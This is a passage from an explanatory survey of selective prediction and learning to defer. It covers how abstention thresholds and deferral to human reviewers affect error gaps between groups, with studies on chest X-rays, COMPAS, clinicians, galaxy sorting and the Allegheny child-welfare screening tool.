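With the plain words, all three models were wrong about more than half of the worst group's kept images, and more abstention lowered their accuracy further. Changing only the class descriptions to species names made the models right about more than half, and more abstention then raised their accuracy. Both results are consistent with Proposition 1.

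With species names, whether abstention widened the gap depends on the measure. For OpenAI CLIP, the difference between the worst group's error rate and the overall rate narrowed slightly, from 18.0 to 17.1 points, but the ratio of the two rates grew from 2.4 to 3.5. At a target of 80% coverage, the worst group's error rate was 28.1%, compared with 22.7% for the group-agnostic reference.

The same experiments show two limits on the finding. When Sahoo and colleagues used the highest logit as the confidence score, with the plain words, the worst group's error rate fell slightly in all three models as coverage fell, but this came with a higher overall error rate, as in the tests described earlier. And on photographs of everyday objects in six settings, the worst setting did not do clearly worse than the reference with either score. Abstention therefore does not always cause the harm, which seems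 to require a misleading cue that also affects the confidence score.

*A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) found a similar problem in drug screening, where the groups are label classes (categories of chemical compound). In its scoring, a correct call earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 5, and sending a compound to the lab loses 0.5. Over 1,000 decisions on the rarer class, a model that never abstained scored −1,496. Abstaining with a standard conformal method improved this only to −1,337, because the method's confident answers were the ones where it was overconfident about that class. Calibrating each class separately raised the score to +220.

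Thresholds can also affect languages differently. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) describes work by Yao and colleagues in which a single threshold accepted English requests more often than requests in other languages. English still had higher coverage when each language had its own threshold, set to give the same error rate on kept cases. Good calibration does not rule out such problems. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) cites tests of Jev, a system from the company TypeSafe AI, in regional languages of Indonesia. Jev was no worse calibrated in these languages than in Indonesian, but it was worse at giving its mistakes lower confidence than its correct answers, which a threshold relies on.

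There is less evidence on demographic groups. *FairlyUncertain* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2024) tested abstention on five standard fairness datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, including Adult and COMPAS. Abstaining reduced errors but not imbalances in outcomes between demographic groups. Those imbalances are a different measure from accuracy, since a lender could make fewer mistakes about both men and women and still approve one group far more often.

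### Predicting numbers

A model that predicts a number, such as a patient's medical costs, can also abstain. It estimates how widely the true value is likely to vary around its prediction (the *conditional variance*) and gives no answer when that variance is too high. The usual error measure is the *mean squared error*, the average of the squared differences between predictions and true values.

In *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021) found that gaps between groups can grow here too. They predicted annual medical expenses from data such as age and body mass index, using records of 662 women and 338 men. As the model answered fewer cases, its error fell for women and rose for men, the smaller group.

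An artificial example in the paper shows how this can happen. The outcome is the sum of two inputs, each between 0 and 1, plus noise. The noise grows with the second input for 90% of people and shrinks with it for the other 10%. A model without data on group membership mostly learns the majority's pattern, so it treats cases with a low second input as safe to predict.

When the first input is 0.5, the model's estimated variance is 0.077 if the second input is 0.1 and 0.173 if it is 0.9. A threshold of 0.1 would therefore keep cases where the second input is 0.1 and reject those where it is 0.9. But the true variances for the minority are 0.185 at 0.1 and 0.065 at 0.9, so the threshold keeps their least predictable cases and rejects their most predictable ones.

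The problem comes entirely from the measure of uncertainty. There is no misleading cue like the chest tube, and the model predicts the outcome equally well for both groups. When Shah and colleagues based the uncertainty measure on the first input alone, which affects the noise in the same way for everyone, errors fell for both groups as coverage fell. The overall error rose slightly.

The medical-costs result is less solid than the artificial example. The test set had only about 200 people, and with a second type of neural network, error rose for both women and men as coverage fell. On another dataset, predicting violent crime in 1,994 American communities, error fell both in communities where at least 20% of residents were Black and in the rest. The researchers then proposed a fairness rule requiring every group's error to fall as coverage falls.

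### Training for the worst-off group

Since large initial gaps are the main problem, Jones and colleagues tried closing them before adding a threshold. Standard training minimises the average *loss*, a penalty for bad predictions, over all examples, so a group with 1% of the examples has little influence. *Group distributionally robust optimization*, or *group DRO*, instead computes the average loss within each group and minimises the highest of these averages.

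Models trained with group DRO had much smaller gaps between groups when they answered every case. When they abstained, accuracy in the worst-off group rose consistently on all five datasets, at about the same rate as in the group-agnostic reference, with small shortfalls on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. Group DRO does not directly control how confident a model is about its mistakes, but the worst-off group's signed margins were much closer to those of the other groups.

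There were a few exceptions. On MultiNLI, accuracy in two groups dropped when the model answered only about 20% of all cases. The researchers checked the 20 examples from those groups on which the model was most confident and found that 17 were mislabeled. At very strict thresholds, an apparent failure for a small group may therefore be due to labeling errors.

The main drawback is that every training example needs a group label. The finished model does not need group labels, but whoever trains it must know which groups matter and which group each person in the data belongs to. A hospital could label old X-rays for support devices, but it would have had no reason to before someone noticed that the model relied on tubes.

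Later studies add practical limits:

- *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that giving more weight to a very small group does not make its few examples representative. With several misleading cues at once, the groups become smaller still.
- *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that the results of group DRO depend on how the researchers divide the data into subgroups. It worked best when reweighting those subgroups could bring the training data close to an unbiased mix.
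- *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO generally corrected models more strongly than retraining only their last layer, but took longer. In one test it raised the minority group's accuracy from almost zero to about half, while lowering confidence scores and the majority's accuracy.

If retraining lowers the model's confidence scores and the operator keeps the old fallback threshold, more cases will fall below it and reviewers will have more work.

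An operator can also leave the model unchanged and set a separate threshold for each group, so that no group's error rate on kept cases exceeds a limit such as 10%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) does this for language models, and warns that a group with a high underlying error rate will then always get fewer answers than a group with a low one. For the patients with fluid but no tube, fewer answers from the model could be an improvement if a radiologist reads the scans it passes on. But the hospital could not give these patients their own threshold, because it does not know who has fluid until someone has diagnosed it.

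## Training a model to choose between itself and a human

Most of the triggers described so far don't depend on who will decide the cases they pass on. A scan goes to a radiologist when the model's score is low, no matter how well that radiologist reads such scans. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed a remedy called learning to defer, which trains the model on the errors of the whole system, including the human's.

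### Charging for the human's errors

Let *s* be 1 when the model passes a case on and 0 when it decides the case itself. Training for ordinary rejection minimises the sum, over all training cases, of

*(1 − s) × model's loss + s × c*

The model's loss can be as simple as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and *c* is the fixed price from Chow's rule. Learning to defer instead minimises the sum of

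*(1 − s) × model's loss + s × (human's loss + d)*

The human's loss measures how bad that person's answer is on the same case, and *d* is an optional penalty for using their time. If the human's loss is the same number *a* on every case, the two formulas are the same when *c* = *a* + *d*. Ordinary rejection is therefore the special case in which the human performs equally well on every case.

Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is inaccurate on the kind without pigment. Ordinary rejection would send these patients to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting this kind, the patients are better off with the model's uncertain answer.

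*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) states that the best rule for an already trained model is to hand a case to the human when the model's expected loss exceeds the human's by at least *d*. Suppose *d* is zero and the model is 70% sure about one patient, who has a type of lesion the doctor gets right 60% of the time. The model should keep that case. If it is 90% sure about a second patient, who has a type the doctor gets right 98% of the time, it should hand the case to the doctor. A fixed confidence threshold of 80% would instead hand over the first case and keep the second.

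The same reasoning applies to the invented lender whose reviewers were wrong on 35% of the cases passed to them, which was better than the model did for group A but not for group B. Passing on only group A's cases would keep group B's total error at 15% instead of raising it to 17.5%, and would lower the overall error rate from 5.89% to 5.64%. However, nobody in group B would get a human review.

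### Three simulated decision-makers

Madras and colleagues trained a second neural network to make the human's decisions in their experiments and gave it information that the model lacked.

| | COMPAS | Heritage Health |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Whether a defendant reoffends | Whether a patient scores above zero on an index of serious illnesses |
| Demographic groups | Black and non-Black defendants | Patients over and under 70 |
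| Extra information for the simulated human | Whether the defendant reoffended violently | The patient's main condition |
| Error rate, simulated human | 24% | 16% |
| Error rate, model alone | 29% | 21% |

This gave an accurate decision-maker. The researchers made a biased one by training the network to widen the gap in error rates between the two groups. They made an inconsistent one by flipping its answers 30% of the time for one subgroup, which was defendants below the average age in COMPAS and men in the health data. The inconsistent decision-maker was less accurate overall than the model.

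They also added a penalty for unequal error rates to the loss:

*weight × ½ × (gap in false positive rates + gap in false negative rates)*

The gaps are between the two demographic groups, and they count the final decisions of the whole system, whoever made them.

Learning to defer gave better trade-offs between accuracy and equal error rates than ordinary rejection did with the accurate and the biased decision-makers. It partly offset the bias by deferring the two groups' cases at different rates. With the inconsistent decision-maker and no fairness penalty, it was more accurate than ordinary rejection at every deferral rate on COMPAS. The best combinations of model and simulated human also outperformed either one alone, so a reviewer who is worse than the model on average can still be useful.

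Much of that gain came from choosing whose cases to pass on. The trained rule passed on fewer cases than ordinary rejection did from the subgroup that the decision-maker handled badly, and more from the other. It could do this because it used the features of each case. A simpler version that only sets thresholds on the model's score treats a young defendant and an old one with the same score alike.

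Madras and colleagues then divided people into four subgroups, by race and age in the COMPAS data and by age and gender in the health data, and recorded the lowest accuracy among the four. The learning-to-defer systems that were most accurate overall also had the highest accuracy for the worst-off subgroup.

The conditions were favourable, however, because the simulated human's weakness exactly followed a single recorded attribute and the model had thousands of the simulated human's answers to learn from. A real judge also cannot know in advance that a defendant will reoffend violently. The experiments show that a model can learn to route cases around a human weakness that is clear in the data, but they do not measure how often real reviewers have such weaknesses.

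### A loss that trains reliably

The number of mistakes is a poor training target because it changes in jumps, which leaves the training process no slope to follow. Researchers therefore minimise a smoother stand-in, called a *surrogate loss*. A surrogate is *consistent* if minimising it leads to the best possible rule, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. According to Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) introduced the first consistent surrogate for learning to defer.

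Mozannar and Sontag compared an earlier method with their new loss function, using photographs in ten categories and a simulated expert who was perfect on some categories and guessed on the rest. Their implementation of the earlier method almost never deferred until the expert knew at least eight categories. The network had fitted its training images so closely that its training loss fell towards zero, which made the expert look worse by comparison everywhere. When the expert knew seven categories, this system was right 90.4% of the time, no better than when the expert knew one. With the new loss function, accuracy was 96.5%.

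The new loss treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The model divides 100% among the ordinary answers and "defer", and the loss on each training case is

*−log(share for the true answer) − h × log(share for "defer")*

where *h* is 1 if the human got the case right and 0 if not. When the human was wrong, only the first term remains, and training pushes the model towards the true answer. When the human was right, training also raises the share for "defer".

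Suppose the answer to a yes-or-no case is "yes" with probability 70%, and the human gets such cases right 80% of the time. The loss is lowest when the shares for "yes", "no" and "defer" are in the ratio 70 : 30 : 80, or 39%, 17% and 44%. The case goes to the human because "defer" has the largest share. If the human were right only 60% of the time, the shares would be 44%, 19% and 37%, and the model would answer "yes". In effect, the model defers when the human's accuracy on that kind of case is higher than the model's highest probability for either answer.

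*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that this loss and its early successors lack realizable consistency, meaning that training can miss a perfect pairing of model and deferral rule even when the chosen type of model allows one. Verma (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that the method's estimates of how often the human is right are not calibrated and may not even be valid probabilities. This matters for checking how well reviewers serve a particular group. In the example, dividing the share for "defer" by the combined share for everything else recovers the human's 80% accuracy (4/9 ÷ 5/9). But a trained model can give "defer" a share of 60%, which would imply that the human is right 150% of the time. Verma's alternative loss gives calibrated estimates and is also consistent.

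Training the model and the deferral rule together also lets the model specialise. Mozannar and Sontag describe a case with two groups, where the human judges the larger one perfectly. A simple model trained on everyone may fit neither group well, but a jointly trained one can concentrate on the smaller group. In 200 simulations with a human who was good at one group, joint training beat separate training by 6.4 percentage points on average. If the humans are good at the smaller group instead, the model may learn little about it and would then serve that group badly when no reviewer was available.

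### A fair human and a wider gap

Mozannar and Sontag also tested groups defined by dialect. Their system sorted 24,783 tweets into hate speech, offensive language or neither, and another program estimated which tweets were in African American English. They again simulated the humans. The table shows how much more often each system wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African American English than other harmless tweets. For the classifier alone, this gap was 23 percentage points. Compare Confidence, introduced in an earlier section, trains the classifier separately from the model that predicts human error.

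| Accuracy of the simulated human | Gap, human alone | Gap, Compare Confidence | Gap, Mozannar and Sontag's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all tweets | 3 points | 45 points | 29 points |
| 75% on African American English, 90% on others | 7 points | 41 points | 37 points |
| 90% on African American English, 75% on others | 8 points | 15 points | 23 points |

In the first row, adding an even-handed human to the classifier nearly doubled the gap under Compare Confidence, even as overall accuracy rose from 88.3% for the classifier alone to 93.2%. The newer loss also widened the gap, but by less. Neither method penalized unequal error rates.

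The smallest gap for a combined system is in the last row, but this is little help to people who write in African American English. The simulated human in that row is no better at judging their tweets than the one in the first row, and is worse at judging everyone else's. The gap probably narrowed because more of other people's harmless tweets were falsely flagged.

In a test on chest X-rays, also with a simulated expert, a rule that sent scans to the expert when the model's confidence fell below a threshold never sent one that the model had called negative. Positive findings were uncommon, so the model was very confident in its negatives, and the expert never received the scans of patients whose disease the model had missed. Methods that also estimated the expert's accuracy made very different choices about which scans to send.

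### Estimating human error from few cases

All of these methods require an estimate of how often the human is right on each kind of case, and a small group may provide little data for one. Suppose a lender's reviewers have decided 20 applications from newcomers and got 17 right. Their observed accuracy is 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 95%. If the model's confidence is 80% for the next newcomer, the lender cannot tell whether the model or a reviewer is more likely to be right. With 1,700 right out of 2,000, the interval would be about 83% to 87%, and the reviewer would be the better choice.

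Mozannar and Sontag's theoretical results suggest that learning to defer needs more data than ordinary rejection, because the system has to learn about the human as well as the task. They also tested a method for when human answers are scarce, using about 5,000 photographs with answers from real crowdworkers and 50,000 without. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict human mistakes, then used its predictions for the rest. The system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the average annotator and 95.1% for Compare Confidence.

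But 5,000 photographs in ten categories is about 500 per category, far more than the 20 newcomers. With so few records, using a model to fill in the missing answers means assuming that reviewers treat newcomers much like applicants who look similar in the data. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many reviewers, since people tend to make similar mistakes. This would give more records for each group but hide differences between loan officers.

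A poor early estimate may also be hard to correct. The system gets data on the human's performance only from cases it passes on, and only if somebody later establishes the right answer. If the first few reviews of newcomers happen to go badly, the system will pass on fewer newcomers and gather less evidence that could correct its estimate. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) raises the same problem for a reviewer who has recovered from a bad spell, and suggests occasionally passing on a case just to gather evidence. Some applicants would then get a decision-maker who is predicted to do worse, for the benefit of later applicants.

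### Reviewers who tire

Even a good estimate of a person's accuracy goes out of date. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which *specificity*, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A model that had learned only their average specificity would defer to these radiologists too little in the early morning and too much later.

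Mou and colleagues let the deferral rule change over time. One version has a separate rule for each position in the working session. Another uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next, to track whether the human's recent answers were right.

They tested both versions on three tasks. For the photograph task, they simulated humans whose accuracy followed the curves of three real annotators over 50 images. With the recurrent network, the system's accuracy rose from 90.4% to 93.7% for the first annotator, 91.5% to 93.7% for the second and 93.9% to 94.8% for the third. Replaying each annotator's 200 actual answers gave similar gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, although the last was too small to distinguish from chance.

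The other two tasks used only simulated humans. For chest X-rays, the researchers took the pattern of fatigue over a week from a study of radiology residents and exaggerated it to make the methods easier to compare. They measured performance by *AUC*, roughly the chance that the system scores a scan with a given finding higher than one without it. The average AUC over 14 findings rose from 0.79 to 0.84 for general patients and from 0.77 to 0.81 for emergency patients. For hate speech, the researchers invented the accuracy curves, and the recurrent network gained 0.9 to 1.4 points.

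Most of the gain on photographs came from learning the usual pattern of the session. Withholding all feedback about the human's answers reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points when the human followed that pattern. Feedback mattered more when accuracy dropped unexpectedly.

Deferring cases to a person can tire that person. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system that counts how many cases the human has already decided. In the paper's simulation, the person's accuracy improves during a warm-up period and then declines with every further case. Once the decline begins, each scan sent to a radiologist makes the radiologist slightly less accurate on later patients' scans, and FALCON accounts for this when choosing whether to defer.

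The table gives accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage.

| Images | Best earlier method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in 100 categories | 71.0% | 74.0% |
| Colon tissue | 83.2% | 84.1% |
| Photographs by emotion | 63.3% | 64.4% |
| Mouse bone | 84.6% | 86.1% |

FALCON also outperformed the alternatives when the simulated human followed a decline measured in real radiologists, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms, though the individual answers were still simulated. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they treat every case as equally tiring, and their simulated errors occur on easy and hard images alike. Mou and colleagues note that fatigue may depend on how hard the case is. If tired readers mainly miss unusual presentations, patients with rare conditions would bear more of the errors than these averages suggest.

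With such a system, the time of day partly determines who decides a case. Of two patients with identical scans, one may get a radiologist at nine and the other the model at noon. That could improve accuracy for both and still affect demographic groups unequally, for example if shift workers tend to come in late. The main results of the two studies are not split by demographic group, so they don't show whether this happens. The simulated reviewers also behave the same way whatever cases the system passes to them, although experiments show that deferral changes how real people decide.

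### Fairness without group labels at the time of decision

A separate project from the same laboratory focused on demographic groups. In *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026) object that the fairness method of Madras and colleagues requires each patient's group when the system is in use, and a clinic may not know it. Their own system, PecMan, needs group labels only during training.

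PecMan first trains a shared image model with extra weight on difficult cases and on groups whose losses differ most from the overall pattern. It then trains a separate classifier for each group. For each new image, another network selects one or more classifiers, the clinician, or both, and a final network combines their answers. The operator sets the minimum share of cases that the models must handle.

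The researchers compared PecMan with several other methods, including Fair L2D, their adaptation of Madras and colleagues' approach. The scores below are AUC on a 0–100 scale, reduced for gaps between groups and averaged over all coverage levels.

| Images | Groups | Accuracy of simulated clinician | Fair L2D | PecMan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Men, women | 98% | 93.6 | 97.2 |
| Mammograms | 55 and under, over 55 | 92% and 98% | 88.6 | 89.7 |
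| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Men, women | 95% | 91.5 | 93.5 |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | White, non-white | 95% | 90.8 | 92.2 |

PecMan scored highest of all the methods on every dataset, but it does not identify a patient's group very reliably. When the models handled half of the skin images, about 30% of that half went to the classifier for the other sex. This did limited harm because each classifier also worked adequately on the other group.

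The clinicians' accuracies in the table are assumptions. Zhang and colleagues set them about three points above the shared image model's accuracy, in line with an earlier comparison of clinicians and AI, and made the errors random. They present this as a controlled benchmark, not a model of real clinical behaviour. In three of the four datasets, the simulated clinician is equally accurate with both groups, so the system cannot learn that clinicians do worse with one of them. The groups are also not especially small. The smallest, mammograms of patients over 55, has 1,356 images.

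Only the mammograms have a clinician who does worse with one group, having misjudged 8% of the younger women. The breakdown of which patients were sent to which decision-maker covers the skin images, not the mammograms, so it is unclear whether PecMan learned to send fewer younger women to that clinician.

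## How people decide the cases passed to them

Researchers usually test deferral by collecting people's answers to every case in advance and calculating how the combined system would have performed. This assumes that a reviewer judges a deferred case as they would if no AI were involved. If that assumption is wrong, the estimated error rate for deferred cases will be wrong too, which matters most for groups with many deferred cases.

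### Missed treatments in a hospital study

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. The cases came from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, which leaves people severely short of breath. Three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, a chronic lung disease. Each has its own standard treatment, and a patient can have any combination of the three or none, so every case involves three separate treatment decisions.

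Each clinician first judged three patients without AI, then six more with a machine-learning model that scored how likely each condition was. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. For the other 134, the message "the model defers to you" replaced only the scores that would probably mislead them. The table covers only the decisions on which the model was usually wrong.

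| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions removed almost all of the extra unneeded treatment they caused, but clinicians missed about as many treatments when they saw no prediction as when they saw a wrong one. The difference in accuracy (62% versus 55%) was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatment from 31% to 42% was.

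The accuracy figures don't show which patients bear this change. Grouped by label class, patients without pneumonia are about as safe from needless antibiotics as they were before the AI, while patients with pneumonia are more likely to go untreated. Jabbour and colleagues note that in respiratory failure, too little treatment may do more harm than too much.

Missed treatments could also rise more in some demographic groups than in others if the model defers their cases at different rates. Suppose it defers 5% of decisions for one group and 30% for another, as in the invented lending example. If clinicians miss 11 more of every 100 needed treatments in deferred cases, the share of needed treatments missed rises by about 0.6 percentage points in the first group and 3.3 points in the second.

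It is unclear why clinicians treated less. They may have taken a missing score as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had to confirm beforehand that a deferral was not evidence either way. Or the conditions with a score may have come to mind more easily. Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work and by only 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore help, but the study was too small to test this properly, and the clinicians who had used such a tool were also older and more often physicians.

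The clinicians in this study were answering an online survey for a $50 gift card, and they might take more care with real patients. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the difference between them and the AI cases, but not the difference between the two AI groups. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals for missed treatment of 22% to 42% without AI and 31% to 53% after deferral.

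The trigger was also unrealistically good because the researchers built it from the patients' known diagnoses. It withheld 28 of the model's 135 predictions, and only about 10% of those 28 were correct. A real trigger would let some wrong predictions through and withhold more correct ones, so the recovery from 50% to 55% is probably close to the best case.

### When most deferred cases are alike

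Deferral also changes the mix of cases that people see, because making a class rare in the training data can cause it to dominate the deferred cases. Pesenti and colleagues tested how this affects the people who judge these cases. They recruited 300 people online, excluded those who left the browser tab more than once, and analysed the answers of the other 226. Each person saw 150 images of galaxies that a learning-to-defer model had passed on, and sorted them into "smooth" and "non-smooth".

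The images came from the same two pools in every condition, and only the proportions differed. Nobody received feedback on their answers.

| Mix of images | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies | Accuracy on all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 50% smooth | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 10% smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

The two approximate figures follow from the overall averages. People did worse on whichever class was more common. When both classes count equally, average accuracy hardly differs between the three mixes, and the mix had no statistically significant overall effect. But most images in an unbalanced set belong to the class people judged worse, so they got about ten percentage points fewer images right.

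People seem to have expected a more even mix. In the condition where only 10% of the galaxies were non-smooth, people called about 43% of the images non-smooth, judging by the accuracy figures. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that this is a *test-taker's effect*, named after students who doubt a correct answer because they have already ticked the same letter several times in a row. In both unbalanced conditions, the longer people had given the same answer before switching, the more likely the switch was to be a mistake. This pattern did not appear in the balanced condition. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers do not consider it conclusive.

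This result is the opposite of the better-known *prevalence effect*, in which people searching for something rare, such as a weapon in luggage or a tumour in a mammogram, tend to miss it. It is unclear which effect would apply to a radiologist. In the earlier chest X-ray test, collapsed lungs were probably still a small minority of the deferred scans. A radiologist might raise too many false alarms, like the galaxy sorters, or miss collapsed lungs, like luggage screeners. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning reviewers that the mix may be uneven, but did not test this.

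### Telling people that the model deferred

People can also decide more accurately when they know that a model has deferred a case to them. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, showed 198 people images from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti and asked whether each one contained an animal. A machine-learning model had deferred all the images. People were right 61.9% of the time when told only that the model had deferred, compared with 58.4% when they saw no message. Most of that gain disappeared when they were also told the model's prediction.

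The predictions did harm because the same images tended to be difficult for both people and the model. When the model was right, people usually were too, so its prediction could not help much. Compared with no message, showing the prediction alone raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on images the model had classified correctly, but lowered it by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, on images the model had misclassified.

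Bondi and colleagues think the notice made people concentrate harder, but they did not measure how long people spent on each image. They also doubt the result would hold for other datasets, uses or levels of expertise.

This finding and the hospital study conflict less than they seem to. Everyone in the wildlife experiment knew an AI was involved, so the experiment measured the effect of the notice, not of adding an AI to the work. Participants also answered only one question per image, whereas the clinicians saw scores for some conditions and a gap for others, which made it easier to read the gap as a "no". In both studies, people did worse when they saw wrong predictions. A possible compromise is to show a short list of plausible answers, though this has fairness problems of its own.

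The wildlife study also suggests that people's overall accuracy is a poor guide to their accuracy on deferred cases. Individual volunteers were correct on 96% of the images that the researchers used to design the deferral rule, while participants in the experiment were correct on only 60% of the deferred images. The two groups were different people, and the researchers had chosen images so that the model was wrong on half, but the drop is still large.

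### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Some of the best evidence on professionals comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When someone reports that a child may be neglected, hotline staff decide whether to investigate the family. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a machine-learning model that uses county records to predict outcomes such as whether the child will enter foster care. The tool's use shows how reviewers deal with a model's mistakes, although it is not selective prediction in the usual sense, because people make every final decision.

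The tool gives each report a score from 1 to 20. For the highest-risk reports, a default rule calls for an investigation unless a supervisor overrides it. About 7.5% of reports get no score because there is too little information, and staff decide those without the tool's help.

For the first year and a half, a software fault fed the tool some wrong inputs, such as zeros instead of a family's real history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault and data on 11,802 reports to test whether staff noticed wrong scores. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigations into the underscored reports led to services for the family, compared with 15% for the others, which suggests that staff had chosen the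 right reports to investigate.

Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports the tool marked for mandatory investigation and 57% of those it marked by mistake. Children whose risk the tool understated were therefore better protected from the fault than families whose risk it overstated.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that staff could look up the original records and had learned the job before the tool existed. Later recruits may be worse at noticing errors.

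### Racial gaps with and without the tool

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares the staff's decisions with a hypothetical system that automatically investigates every child with a score of 15 or more. The automatic system would have investigated Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than for white children, while the gap under the staff's decisions was 9 points.

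The county then supplied corrected data. The table shows the results from *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
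| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main finding held after the data were corrected, but the finding that the tool alone was more accurate than staff who used it did not. In the original data, accuracy was 51.0% for the tool alone and 46.5% for staff who used it. In the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%, and the researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which is better.

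The corrected data also weaken the case for a cut-off score of 15. Cheng and colleagues chose it partly because the tool, deciding alone, would then investigate about as many children as staff did. In the corrected data, it would investigate about 59% of Black and white children combined, while staff investigated about 47%. Staff decisions were still more even in relative terms. Black children were 16% more likely than white children to be investigated when staff decided, and would have been 36% more likely if the tool had decided alone.

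Interviews with staff suggest that scarce data caused some of the tool's errors. Nine of the 13 people interviewed thought the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with county services and too low if they had little. One caseworker gave the example of people with private insurance, who leave fewer county records because they see private therapists. Staff said they corrected for this by weighing the details of the call. They may have overestimated the problem, since receiving public benefits was associated with lower scores for 45% of families, according to county documents.

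In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) call the comparison with an automatic system "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They instead compared staff decisions before and after the county introduced it, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, staff investigated reports about Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports about white children. The tool cut this gap by 3.3 points overall, and by 6.0 points among the highest-risk reports, which usually fall under the default rule.

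Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped develop the tool. Their yearly estimates also suggest that the overall gap widened again after the initial drop, although the improvement for the highest-risk reports lasted.

The two research groups answer different questions, and their results are compatible. The gap was smallest when staff used the tool, somewhat larger when they worked without it, and would have been largest if the tool had decided alone.

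A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, because children in one group may need help more often. Rittenhouse and colleagues also counted the reports that staff chose not to investigate but that ended with a child in foster care within six months. After the tool arrived, this rate fell from 1.50% to 1.17% for white children and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black children. Both rates fell by about the same number of percentage points, but the rate for Black children was still more than twice as high.

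Critics also object to the information the tool uses. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) audited the tool with the American Civil Liberties Union. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023) quotes the audit's finding that some predictors cast "permanent suspicion" on families and give them no recourse. A careful reviewer can disregard such a predictor in one case, but it will count against the family again when the next report comes in.

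Evidence from other places is mixed. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a field experiment in which giving child-protection workers access to a risk score reduced racial gaps in investigations of low-risk children. However, only about 4% of the children in that system were Black, whereas over half of reports in Allegheny County involved Black children.

Judges in Kentucky widened racial differences in jailing before trial after they began to receive a risk score, according to a 2019 study by Albright cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues. Judges in whiter counties followed the score more closely, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black.

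### Waiting times and differences between reviewers

Even a reviewer who makes no mistakes needs time, and deferred cases tend to take longer than others. Bondi and colleagues estimate that a person needs 5 to 10 seconds for a difficult wildlife image and 1 second for an easy one. If the model defers 1% of a month's images, people have at most about 3 hours of work. The researchers compare this with 302 hours for checking every image, but that figure assumes 10 seconds for each. With 1 second for the easy images, the total would be about 33 hours, so deferral would save about 30 hours rather than 299.

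Studies that measure waiting times by group are hard to find, but different deferral rates alone can make one group wait longer. If the invented lender's model answers immediately and reviews take equally long for both groups, members of group B wait six times as long on average, because their applications go to a reviewer six times as often.

Waits also grow faster than the number of deferred cases. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one reviewer and cases that arrive at random, the average time in weeks from arrival to decision is

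*1 / (cases the reviewer can handle per week − cases that arrive per week)*

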